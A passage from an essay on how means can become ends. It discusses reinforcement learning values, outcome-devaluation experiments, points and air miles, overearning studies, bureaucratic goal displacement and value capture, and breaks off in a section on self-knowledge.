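| After trip 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| After trip 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
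| After trip 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| After trip 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

The car loses value only on the second trip and the key only on the third. After five wasted trips, the key still has half its original value. How many trips she would make depends on what else she could do. If an evening at home were worth 5 to her, she would make all five trips and then stay home.

The delay of one trip per step comes from the simplest form of the rule. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a common extension, the eligibility trace, which is a temporary record of the steps just taken. It lets a single surprise correct the values of several steps at once. With a trace, the key could lose value on the first trip, but the learner, unlike the planner, would still have to make that trip.

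### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists looked for this difference in animals by spoiling a reward after training, a procedure they call outcome devaluation. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then take the lever away and make the food repellent to the rat, usually with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Then they return the lever but deliver no food, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something bad. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined its knowledge that the lever brings this food with its knowledge that the food is now bad. Psychologists call such an action *goal-directed*. If the rat presses as much as ever, they call the action a *habit*, which the lever or the cage triggers regardless of the food's value.

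Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food for nothing. They then used illness to put some rats off the earned food and the others off the free food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. When no food was available, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. So the rats' pressing depended on whether they still wanted the food it had earned, which is planning in at least a simple sense.

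A year later Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses cut back when the food became repellent, but rats that had earned food with 500 presses kept pressing as before. *Investigating habits*, a review of the methods in this field, presents Adams's experiment as an early test of whether an animal works for an expected outcome or responds by reflex. For decades psychologists took this to show that practice gradually turns goal-directed actions into habits.

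Even in rats, long training does not always produce habits. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, trained rats on schedules that rewarded them according to the number of presses. The rats remained goal-directed after long training, and their control even seemed to grow. Habits form more readily when food becomes available after a time interval, so that pressing faster brings little extra. Rats that can choose between two responses also tend to stay goal-directed. Repetition seems to produce habits mainly when there is little to decide and effort is only loosely connected to reward.

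The chocolate example has several steps, but most of these experiments have one. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught sixteen thirsty rats a sequence of two actions. To get sugar water, some had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the rest had to do the reverse. After a single session with sugar water, half the rats got the nauseating injection immediately, and the others got it six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. In a test the next day, without any sugar water, the rats injected immediately performed the second action, which came just before the reward, less often than the other rats, but they performed the first action just as often.

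This result only superficially resembles the first row of the table after the chocolate went bad, where the shop has lost value and the key hasn't. The shop lost value because the woman went there and faced the chocolate, whereas these rats had not used the chain since falling ill. A second experiment is even harder to explain by temporal-difference learning. The experimenters removed the lever and the chain and let half of another sixteen rats taste the sugar water again after their injection. These rats later performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only plain water. A learner using only the temporal-difference rule could not have done this, because the tasting involved neither action and would have left the first action's stored value unchanged.

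Balleine and colleagues suggest instead that the two actions depend on different processes. The sight of the second lever or chain excites the rat through its association with the sugar water, and the illness removes that excitement directly. The first action depends on how much the rat thinks the sugar water is worth, and the rat finds out that its worth has changed only by tasting it. They call this *incentive learning*.

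If people also work this way, someone may pursue a means for years because she hasn't discovered that she no longer likes the end. The saver who planned to travel may not have been abroad since she was thirty, and she could still be saving for a trip she would hate. Her estimate of how much she would enjoy travel is out of date, but she wants to go and knows what the money is for, so her saving would be neither a habit nor a confusion about her goals.

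### People are harder to train

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues first demonstrated that practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. They adapted the procedure for 31 volunteers in a brain scanner, who saw abstract images and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos. Sixteen trained on one day and fifteen on three. They then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which no longer delivered any food. The volunteers who had trained on one day pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while those who had trained on three days kept pressing for it.

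De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such habits and failed every time. In their first experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six training trials and the others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. On average, the students cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent and their responses for the other wrist by only 2 per cent, and the longer training had no significant effect on this difference. When another experiment used loud noises instead of shocks, the people with the most training again behaved much like those with the least. In a third experiment, 43 people earned coins until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins cost them points. They ignored the bad coins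 equally well whether they had practised the response 32 times or 160.

The last two attempts copied Tricomi's experiment closely, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. People with three days of training pressed their keys far more than the others, averaging 11,407 presses against 2,105 in Amsterdam. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, and to a similar degree. One hint of a difference was that the Amsterdam volunteers with more training agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Apparently an action can feel more automatic and still change as soon as the person stops wanting the result.

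Differences between the experiments might explain the failures. Tricomi's scanner was noisy and perhaps stressful, which could have made it harder for people to think about what they were doing. De Wit and colleagues also reminded their volunteers each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more, while Tricomi's volunteers heard this only on the first day. But larger studies have since failed to find the effect too. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), a group that included Tricomi, ran the experiment in several laboratories and found no overall effect of longer training (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*). *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* describes a further repeat with 123 people, in a scanner as in the original, in which longer training again made no difference.

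When Pool and colleagues sorted the volunteers by how they behaved, most people in both groups had barely adjusted their pressing after eating their fill. They took this to mean that many people had formed a habit within a day, so two more days of training could add little. People who reported more stress were more likely to press as if by habit after the short training.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think these people still wanted the food. A volunteer who is full of M&Ms knows she won't have to eat the ones she wins. She may want them for later, think a high score will please the experimenter, or press out of boredom. To rule out such motives, the researchers replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that counted towards a cash payment. After training, they announced that gold would now *reduce* the payment. Most of the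 107 students adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who kept pressing for gold were more often students who had misunderstood the announcement, judging by how pleasant they later said they found gold. The researchers also reanalysed data from the two large snack studies and found that people appeared more habitual where the meal had reduced their desire for the food less.

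An experimenter who thinks she has removed the reward may have removed only one reason for wanting it, as with money in the removal test. The cash version is the cleaner experiment, and I find its explanation of the earlier results more convincing than the idea that people form rigid habits in one short session.

Habits show up when people have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave their old, trained response when they had to act very fast, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people chose between the arms of a maze, and longer training had a reliable effect even after the researchers reduced the task to a single stage. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played during daily life. Players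 with longer training were less sensitive to a reward losing its value, as the theory predicts, but the keenest players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

Contingency degradation, another standard test, has not helped. In this test, the reward stays good but the action starts to prevent it instead of bringing it about. A person acting from habit should carry on regardless. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reported that the degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

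Laboratory training may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with a weaker habit, even when it was stale. The habit made no such difference in a meeting room. The cinema setting seems to have kept people eating even though the reward was spoiled.

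The saver has made a transfer on the same day every month for thirty years, usually with nothing to decide. Those are good conditions for forming a habit. But most of the clearer laboratory evidence concerns slips that people make in a hurry, and she has a month to think before each payment. If she reads her statement, remembers that she no longer wants to travel and still pays in, the kind of habit that makes someone press the wrong key doesn't seem enough to explain it.

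### Two kinds of control in one person

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, tested for planning and stored values together without devaluing any reward. In their two-step task, a person first chooses between two options, say left and right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but each occasionally leads to the other screen. On either screen, she makes a second choice that may win a reward, and the chances of winning change gradually during the game.

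Unusual rounds help distinguish the two strategies. Suppose she chooses left, lands on the yellow screen against the odds, and wins. If she relies on stored values, she will tend to choose left again, because left came before a win. If she plans, she will choose right, because yellow now looks promising and right is more likely to lead there. Researchers call the first strategy *model-free* control and the second *model-based* control, because only the second uses a model of the world.

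Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both stored values and planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a more recent study of alcohol use disorder, found a similar mix. It fitted a weight to each person's choices, with 0 for pure model-free control and 1 for pure planning, and the average was 0.63. Daw and colleagues also measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain where earlier work had found signals resembling the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. They expected the signal to follow stored values alone, but it reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as the person's choices. This makes a separate habit system that works independently of planning seem unlikely.

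Others have questioned how much one can infer from the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that a learner without any model of the world can sometimes make the choices that researchers take as a sign of planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that small changes in the task's design can have the same effect. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the opposite doubt. Someone who has learned "left, then the upper picture" as a single routine may repeat all of it after a win, and so appear to rely on a stored value for "left". The mixture is therefore well supported as a description of people's choices, but less so as a description of the mental processes that produce them.

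It is also doubtful that stored values and habits are the same thing, though many researchers have treated them that way. A stored value is an estimate that a person can weigh against other options. In a habit of the older kind, the sight of the key by the door sets her hand moving without any estimate of worth. If the two were the same, people who rely more on stored values in the two-step task should be worse at dropping an action after its reward has gone bad. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) compared the two tests and found that people who planned more were better at dropping the action, but how much they relied on stored values made no difference. In the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with *goal-directed* behaviour, though this finding was exploratory.

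### Why a lagging value is not yet an end

A rat that keeps working for food it would refuse to eat seems to be in persisting pursuit, as does a person who presses a key out of habit for a snack she no longer wants to eat. If she says she doesn't want any more of it, she is right, so she has no false belief about her ends and the snack is not a mistaken end. A strong pull towards a key or a balance might lead someone to believe she wants it for itself, but that would be a further step, and the devaluation experiments didn't ask people what they took their ends to be.

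It is harder to rule out that an action has become an end in itself. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after its food has been spoiled might have come to enjoy pressing, and a short test can't exclude this. Later behavior is better evidence. When Balleine and colleagues again gave their rats the spoiled sugar water as the reward for the two-action chain, the rats quickly cut back on both actions. If they had come to want either action for itself, they should have kept doing at least some of it.

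The temporal-difference rule makes this point more exact. In the chocolate example, the reward r for holding the key is always zero. All of the key's 8.1 comes from what follows it, so once the chocolate is worthless, the key's value falls towards 0, however slowly. Suppose instead that the woman has come to enjoy holding the key, and that this is worth 2 to her. The key's value then starts at 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 and falls only towards 2 as the wasted trips go on. In both cases she still picks up the key in the first week. The difference appears only after many trips, when she still cares about the key if she enjoys holding it but has otherwise stopped.

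If effort had only a stored value from past rewards for the people who chose harder maths, their taste for it should disappear over weeks without rewards. If they had come to want effort for itself, that taste should fade somewhat and then level off.

The rule also changes only the stored value V and takes the reward r as given. A learner with only this rule could therefore never acquire a new end, because no amount of repetition would turn the key into a reward. This is a problem for Mill's account of money. If his "association" is just a stored value, it explains why a man might go on wanting money for some time after he has lost interest in everything it buys, but not why a miser never stops. For that, something must change what he finds rewarding. Incentive learning shows that such changes happen, since experience altered how much the sugar water was worth to the rats. But the rats already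 drank it for its own sake, whereas a miser's love of money would require a means to become rewarding in itself.

I think the learner still wants the key as a means, even though she need not be thinking of anything it leads to when she reaches for it. One could object that she already wants the key for itself, since her stored value of 8.1 contains no record of chocolate. But that value is an estimate of later reward, and she lowers it when the reward fails to arrive. If she wanted the key for itself, she wouldn't need to lower it for that reason. Her stored value is closer to the shortcut in calculation that Yudkowsky called an instrumental value, and it has gone out of date.

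An out-of-date shortcut can last a long time, though. The rule corrects the value of a situation only when the learner moves on from it and finds out what follows. The woman with the key soon learns that her trips are pointless, because each one ends in front of the chocolate. The saver pays in every month, but in thirty years she may never have taken money out and been disappointed by what it bought, so she may have had no evidence against the high value she places on the balance. (If each uneventful month counts as moving on, the value should slowly fade.) Thirty years of attachment to a balance is therefore weaker evidence of an acquired end than it seems, at least in someone who never spends.

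## Money, points and scores pursued for themselves

The saver's balance is a number that stands for things she could buy. Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003), in *Medium maximization*, call such a token a *medium*. People receive it as the immediate reward for their effort and can trade it for something they want, but it has no value in itself. Money, air miles and loyalty points are all examples. The saver had thirty years to grow attached to her balance, but in the experiments of Hsee and colleagues, points that people had only just heard of changed what they chose.

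### Sixty points or a hundred

*Medium maximization*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which students chose between a short task and a slightly longer one. One group worked directly for ice cream. Another group worked for points they could exchange for ice cream. Vanilla required 50 to 99 points, and pistachio required 100.

| | Six-minute task | Seven-minute task | What students chose |
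|---|---|---|---|
| Without points | A gallon of vanilla | A gallon of pistachio | About three quarters chose the short task |
| With points | 60 points, enough for vanilla | 100 points, enough for pistachio | More than half chose the long task |

Both groups faced the same choice between six minutes of work for vanilla and seven for pistachio. There is nothing wrong with preferring pistachio, but it is odd that more students chose it when there were points, since the points added nothing to what they could get.

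Hsee and colleagues' explanation, quoted in Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Love Reward Points*, is that people "often fail to fully skip the medium". A student who ignored the points would consider only how much work each kind of ice cream takes. Students who don't fully ignore the points also compare them, and 100 points for seven minutes (about 14 a minute) looks better than 60 points for six minutes (10 a minute). The researchers call this an *illusion of advantage*.

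They describe two further illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward feel certain. If a task always earns ten raffle tickets, someone watching her tickets pile up may feel that she is earning something definite, even though the prize is uncertain. A medium can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose a woman thinks an hour of her time is worth four songs. Her first hour of work earns ten songs, her second earns five more and her third only two more, so she should stop after two hours. Now suppose that she earns 100 points every hour instead, and that 100 points buy ten songs, 200 buy fifteen and 300 buy seventeen. The third hour earns as many points as the first, so she may well work it.

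Air miles have the same effect on a larger scale. According to a calculation in Pacific Standard, a member of Delta's frequent-flyer programme would have to spend about $2,000 on tickets to earn a flight worth roughly $120. At that rate, a traveller who pays $100 extra for a flight because it earns 500 more miles gets about $6 back.

None of this shows that anyone wanted points for their own sake. The students traded their points for ice cream as soon as the task was over, which a person who loved points would have been sorry to do. They seem to have relied on the rule that more points are better, which is true in nearly every shop but didn't help them here. That is a mistake about means, like the brother's when he gives his sister a drug that doesn't work. The students would have mistaken points for an end only if they had also believed that points were what they were after.

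The miles that George Clooney's character collects in the film *Up in the Air* are a better candidate for an acquired end. *Means versus Ends* (Hsieh, 2013), a dissertation on reward points, opens with the character explaining that he tries not to spend a nickel unless it adds to his mileage account. "The miles are the goal," he says. If he means it, he would still want miles if the airline stopped exchanging them for flights, whereas the students would presumably not have wanted points they couldn't exchange for ice cream.

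### Were the points a sign of quality?

The students might have reasoned that an ice cream costing 100 points must be better than one costing 50, as shoppers often do with prices. If so, they were still thinking about the ice cream but drew a bad inference about it. *From inherent value to incentive value* describes a similar inference from effort. Across five studies, people who were looking for the best outcome took pointless effort as a sign that an outcome was better, and so valued it more.

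The pistachio task also took more effort when there were no points, and most students turned it down. But an extra minute is a weaker sign of quality than a requirement of twice as many points, so this result isn't conclusive.

An experiment with airlines is harder to explain that way. In *Irrelevant Information and Mediated Intertemporal Choice*, Van Osselaer and Alba (2004) studied how people choose between loyalty programmes. As Hsieh describes it, both airlines offered the same reward for the same purchases and the same total points, but awarded the points in a different order. Most people chose the airline that gave more points for the first purchase. The points couldn't signal a better reward, because the reward was identical. Van Osselaer and Alba also found that points influenced even people who had useful information such as prices and could easily see that the points were irrelevant,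 so the points did more than break ties.

Even here, people may have carried over a sensible policy from ordinary life. A real traveller might move house or change jobs before she finishes collecting, and in many programmes she could still exchange the points she had for something. It would then be reasonable for her to prefer getting points early, even if doing so gained nothing in the experiment.

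Researchers have generally treated the effect as real. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite both papers for the claim that a medium distorts choices by drawing attention to itself, beyond the final consumption it brings. But Hsieh wrote in 2013 that it was still unclear how robust the effect was and what caused it.

Hsieh's first study used a similar design. Participants first read a made-up article arguing either that markets never really change or that they can. They then imagined putting $5,000 into a three-year deposit at one of two bank branches. The branch five minutes away offered $100 immediately, and the branch six minutes away offered $150 in three years. (When Hsieh asked 74 other people to choose between those two sums, 86 per cent wanted the $100 now.) For some participants, the branches gave 100 or 150 points that led to the same rewards. The points swayed people who had read that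 markets can change more than those who had read the opposite. Hsieh's explanation is that people who believe in change pay attention to process, and collecting points is a process.

With only 69 people in four groups of about 17, the study is too small to show much about who is susceptible to points. Choosing the more distant reward isn't foolish, since turning $100 into $150 over three years is a return of more than 14 per cent a year. As with the ice cream, the only evidence of a mistake is that points affect people's choices when they shouldn't. A later study in the dissertation found that advertising which emphasised the final reward did not make susceptible people less susceptible, which suggests that pointing out what the points are for may not clear up the confusion.

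### Eleven chocolates

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, tested whether people would keep earning a reward after they had more of it than they could use. They call this *overearning* and note that it is hard to identify in real life because nobody knows the right amount to earn. So they designed a setting in which a surplus was useless.

Bownds (2013) quotes their description of the procedure. Each participant sat at a computer with a headset for two five-minute phases. In the first phase, she could listen to music or press a key that interrupted it with a noise, and a certain number of noises earned her a chocolate. She couldn't eat anything until the second phase, when she could no longer earn chocolates. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) adds that the noise sounded like sawing wood, and that participants knew from the start that they couldn't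 take leftovers with them.

"High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 noises. On average they earned 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, so they listened to at least 214 noises when 86 would have earned everything they ate. "Low earners" needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned 2.5 on average. To check that the high earners hadn't just lost their appetite, the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would be satisfying. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that the most common answer was four.

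Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to *mindless accumulation*, which means working until one is tired instead of until one has enough. This rule rarely causes problems when pay is low, because people get tired before they have enough. The low earners listened to about 300 noises and still had fewer than four chocolates. When pay is six times higher, people who follow the same rule work well past the point where they should have stopped. The researchers speculate that people acquired the rule when they had to accumulate what they could to survive.

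But perhaps the participants enjoyed watching their total rise on the computer, and a high total could have been a minor end in itself, as a high score is in a game. Or they may have been unsure how hungry they would be and earned a few extra to be safe, which took little effort at 20 brief noises per chocolate. Boredom or a wish to please the experimenter might also have kept them going, as in the experiments where people pressed keys for snacks they were sick of.

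A second experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates and had to get through all of them in three minutes, so earning too many meant rushing through them. The ideal number averaged 6.6, or about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who started straight away earned an average of 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke. Those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

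Asking participants how many jokes they wanted brought their totals down almost exactly to the number that was best for reading. This should not have happened if they had wanted a high total for its own sake. They seem instead never to have considered how many jokes they wanted. The question may also have hinted that the researchers had a modest number in mind, but that wouldn't explain why the people who were asked ended up happier.

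In another version, some participants learned after earning twelve chocolates that they had reached their limit. Because they could still listen to the noise if they liked, this is a real removal test for the work. They listened to less of it than the people without a limit, and they too were happier. So the work was only a means. We learn less about the chocolates, because a participant who wanted a high total would also have stopped once the total could no longer rise.

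The overearners don't exactly fit any of the three conditions. They come closest to persisting pursuit, since they kept earning something they had no further use for without seeming to want it for itself. But in persisting pursuit a person has stopped wanting what the means was for, whereas these participants still wanted chocolate and had never worked out how much. It is more useful to ask such a person how much she wants than what it is for, and she can usually answer.

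Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020), in *When enough is not enough*, also found overearning in a laboratory study of 153 people, especially among those who scored high on a measure of greed. In a further study, they tested 185 people, 133 of whom returned for a second session. The participants overearned less the second time, presumably because they had learned something from their first surplus, but they still overearned. If mindlessness were the only cause, we would expect wasting most of their chocolates once to be enough of a reminder.

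Greed may explain some of the remaining overearning. In a follow-up survey, Zeelenberg and colleagues found signs that greedy people overearn because they care more about pursuing wealth, not because they dislike the work less. Some people who overearn may have come to want wealth for its own sake, even if others only forget to stop. An experiment's average result can combine both groups.

*Mind over money* (2026) reported that people overearned more after seeing cues related to money, and that the cues affected people less if they had done an eight-minute guided meditation. This fits the idea that overearning comes from inattention, but earlier claims about the effects of reminding people of money have often failed to replicate.

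Earning chocolates in an experiment is very different from earning a living. American output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell by less than 10 per cent, and Chicago Booth Review raises the possibility that people are overearning. But workers can keep what they earn and spend it on things that didn't exist in 1950. Hsee says only that his results might apply to real life. The experiments suggest that the saver might keep accumulating money without valuing it for its own sake, because she has never asked herself how much would be enough.

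### Rules that become ends

In all these experiments, the person who earned the medium also enjoyed what it bought. But at work, people often pursue a measure that someone else chose, for a purpose that isn't their own.

The sociologist Robert Merton described how officials can start to value rules for their own sake in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy works only if its officials apply the rules reliably, so it encourages more devotion to the rules than the work strictly needs. The prospect of regular promotion and a pension also encourages officials to conform. Merton thought that officials' feelings then shift from the aims of the organisation to the details of its rules. They come to treat the rules as absolute, and the devotion that generally makes them efficient stops them from adapting to unforeseen cases. Merton called this the *displacement of goals*,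 in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Balchen had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, so the naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been out of the country and didn't qualify. It said it couldn't treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil, because that was an international question beyond its authority.

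The story doesn't show that anyone at the bureau had come to value the residence rule for its own sake. An official might have refused Balchen because he feared for his pension, in which case the rule was a means to his own security. Or he might have thought he had no power to decide who owned part of Antarctica. Merton's theory applies only if the official cared about the rule itself, and Balchen would have received the same letter whichever motive the official had. Merton offered the case as an illustration and called for research on how organisations shape the people in them.

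Yudkowsky (2007), in *Lost Purposes*, explains how an organisation can lose sight of its aims even if none of its members change what they want. A shopper who hears that the shop has run out of chocolate can drop her whole plan, because one mind can keep track of what each step was for. But if an organisation pays somebody each time he opens a car door, because door openings are easy to count, he has no reason to care whether the driver reaches the shop or whether anybody enjoys the chocolate.

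Yudkowsky argues that every link between an action and its distant purpose loses some information and some incentive. Either loss can occur without the other. A fencer who learned to parry from a teacher may want to win but not know why a parry works, so he may not notice when he should do something else. The man at the car door may know that the shop is empty, but explaining the purpose to him won't help, because he still gets paid for opening the door and lacks an incentive to stop.

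American schools are Yudkowsky's main example of both. Politicians need to look busy before the next election, and officials need progress they can measure this year. The committees that buy textbooks compare them by how many subjects they cover, so publishers include more than a teacher can get through. Only the children have to learn from the books, and they can't vote or sit on the committees. Yudkowsky cites a survey from the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80 per cent of primary-school teachers spent less than an hour a week on science, and he blames time spent preparing for compulsory tests in other subjects. The explanation is plausible, but he presents it as something he has heard and doesn't compare these schools with schools that had no such tests.

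### Paid for the measure, or attached to it

Yudkowsky also mentions a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. The story doesn't show that the factory's managers were confused about their goals. A manager who wants his bonus, and knows it depends on the number of shoes, has good reason to make small ones. Making them is a means to his own end, and it doesn't help people with cold feet because he was never trying to help them. His superiors weren't confused either, and didn't look closely because they also wanted to report success.

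Suppose the ministry stops counting shoes and starts paying managers by customer satisfaction. A manager who only wanted his bonus will immediately order larger shoes. But one who has come to care about the count itself, perhaps after years of his factory topping the list, will miss it and may keep a private tally. If he first wanted a high count for his bonus, or because he thought it meant people had warm feet, he has an acquired end.

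Another manager might have told everyone that the count was what mattered, but only because he assumed that more shoes meant more people properly shod. He is horrified when he sees a crate of shoes that would fit a doll, and he realizes that he had a mistaken end. In a fourth factory, workers keep cutting small soles for weeks because the patterns are still on the tables and nobody has thought to change them. This is persisting pursuit, like that of the factory workers in Allport's evidence who kept up a fast pace after the incentive for it had ended.

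The four managers make the same tiny shoes while the quota lasts, so seeing a bad measure divert an organisation from its purpose tells us very little about whether people mistake means for ends. A new measure would be enough to redirect the manager who wants his bonus, but the manager who loves the count might resist it even if he would earn more under it.

Yudkowsky's other example is university students, most of whom resemble the first manager. A student who needs a degree to get a job sits through a useless course, intending to forget it after the exam. She knows the course is only a means to the degree, so if her time is wasted, the fault lies with the requirement.

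### Value capture

Some students go to university because they love a subject and leave caring mainly about their grades. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*, in a paper of that name (2024). A person starts with rich, subtle values that she may never have put fully into words. She then enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do. Nguyen's examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes and retweets on Twitter, citation rates, and school rankings.

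He thinks people are vulnerable to this because a clear number is easier to reason with than a vague ideal, and easier to defend to other people. A young philosopher who tells a hiring committee that she has been growing wiser will have trouble proving it, but anyone can count her articles in highly ranked journals. After years of justifying her work to others by that count, she may start to justify it to herself the same way.

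According to Nguyen, someone who lives by a measure such as a step count loses some of her autonomy, because directing her own life includes working out what she values and revising it in the light of experience. A runner might discover after some months that what she likes about running is being alone in the woods, and choose her routes accordingly. If she lives by her step count, she lets the company that designed the device decide what matters in her running. Institutions also tend to choose measures that are easy to add up and compare across very different people, so the measures leave out whatever is particular to one person or place. Nguyen compares adopting such measures as values to buying one's values off the rack instead of having them tailored.

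His most detailed example, taken from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the ranking of American law schools. Some schools train lawyers for corporate firms, while others concentrate on research or on serving poor communities. Before a magazine began to rank them all on one scale, applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted, and so about what kind of lawyer they hoped to be. With the ranking, an applicant can simply try to get into the highest-ranked school that will take her, and she may never notice that she hasn't considered what kind of lawyer she hopes to be.

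Nguyen doesn't object to scores in themselves. In games, he writes, players take on a simple goal such as getting a ball into a net, care about it intensely for an hour and then drop it. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scores can be so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work. One difference is that players choose a game and can leave it, whereas employees usually can't avoid the measures that determine their pay.

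Value capture doesn't correspond to any one of the three conditions, partly because a score need not be a means at all. Walking makes a person healthier, for example, and a step count is only a rough record of the walking. Value capture also often changes a person's idea of what health is. A version of the removal test is still useful. Suppose a man notices that his tracker registers more steps if he ties it to the dog. If he is content to sit on the sofa and watch the number rise, the number has become an end for him. If the trick seems pointless to him, he cares about the walking or about what it does for him.

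Even if he refuses to use the dog, he may be mistaken about his end. Suppose he says his goal is 10,000 steps a day and gives up swimming because the tracker doesn't count it. When a doctor tells him that swimming was doing him more good, he goes back to the pool, because he had wanted health all along. A third man no longer cares about his health but paces round the kitchen at ten to midnight out of habit. Nguyen's description could cover all of them, since each lets the number dominate his decisions. It doesn't cover somebody who chases a number only because his employer pays him for it, if he still thinks about his own life in his own terms.

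One reply to Nguyen is that clear measures help people act on the values they already have. Someone who vaguely wants to be fit can always tell herself that she is fit enough. A step count makes that harder to believe, and may get her out walking on a wet evening. A philosopher who says she cares only about wisdom can likewise call any idle month a period of reflection. Rankings can also help outsiders. A law school applicant who has never met a lawyer may have no better guide, whereas one whose parents are lawyers might learn from them which schools suit her.

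Much of this is true, and Nguyen can accept it, because a person can use a measure without letting it settle what she values. The disagreement is over how easily people can do that. The woman with the step count is using her tracker as a tool if she leaves it at home when she has a bad knee. But the reply doesn't apply if she walks on the knee to protect a streak, since she is then following the measure at the expense of the value it was supposed to help with. She could say in either case that the tracker keeps her honest, so her saying it doesn't show which case she is in.

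The experiments offer Nguyen limited support. They show that a number from outside can change what people choose within minutes, even when it carries no information. But asking people a single question about how many jokes they want can undo much of the effect, which suggests that a new number influences people only weakly. Nguyen is concerned with measures that people have lived by for years and that their colleagues and employers live by too. His evidence for those is mostly recognisable cases, which are better evidence that value capture happens than of how often it happens.

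Some people also have no earlier value for a score to capture. A girl who has received marks since she was six may have wanted high ones before she had any view about what learning was for. Her teachers wanted them as a sign of learning, and her parents as a way into a good university, but she never wanted them as a means to either. By the definition used here, her marks are not an acquired end, even if she now wants them for their own sake. If someone asks her at eighteen what they are for, she may stare as blankly as the people in Soares's essay, though she hasn't forgotten an earlier reason.

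## Not knowing why one wants something

The girl who wants high marks can't say what they are for because she never had a reason. Other people readily give a reason for wanting something, but it isn't their real reason.

People can fail to know what they value in several ways. They may not know that they want something at all. The saver might crave her brother's respect, and everyone at the family lunch might see it except her. *Self-Knowledge* (2004), a review, reports that psychologists most often explain such ignorance by repression, but it also covers cases where nobody has a motive to stay ignorant.

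She may also know that she wants a large balance without knowing whether she wants it for itself. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky fears that the brain does little to distinguish means from ends. "We should ban guns" is a belief about a means and "we should save lives" is a belief about an end, but they don't feel different in the way that sight feels different from sound. She may also know that she wants to see Lisbon but be wrong about how much she will like it.

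Someone who mistakes a means for an end does not know whether she wants the thing for itself. The most famous experiments on self-knowledge tested whether people know what caused their choices, which is a different question.

### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the cause through introspection. The explanation is right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible and wrong otherwise, and the person can't tell which.

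Their best-known evidence came from a failed experiment. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked passers-by to judge the quality of some clothing. They tried to vary its smell and failed, but found that its position affected people's judgments. In one version, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

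In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising a related pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students still remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when asked for their reasons. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

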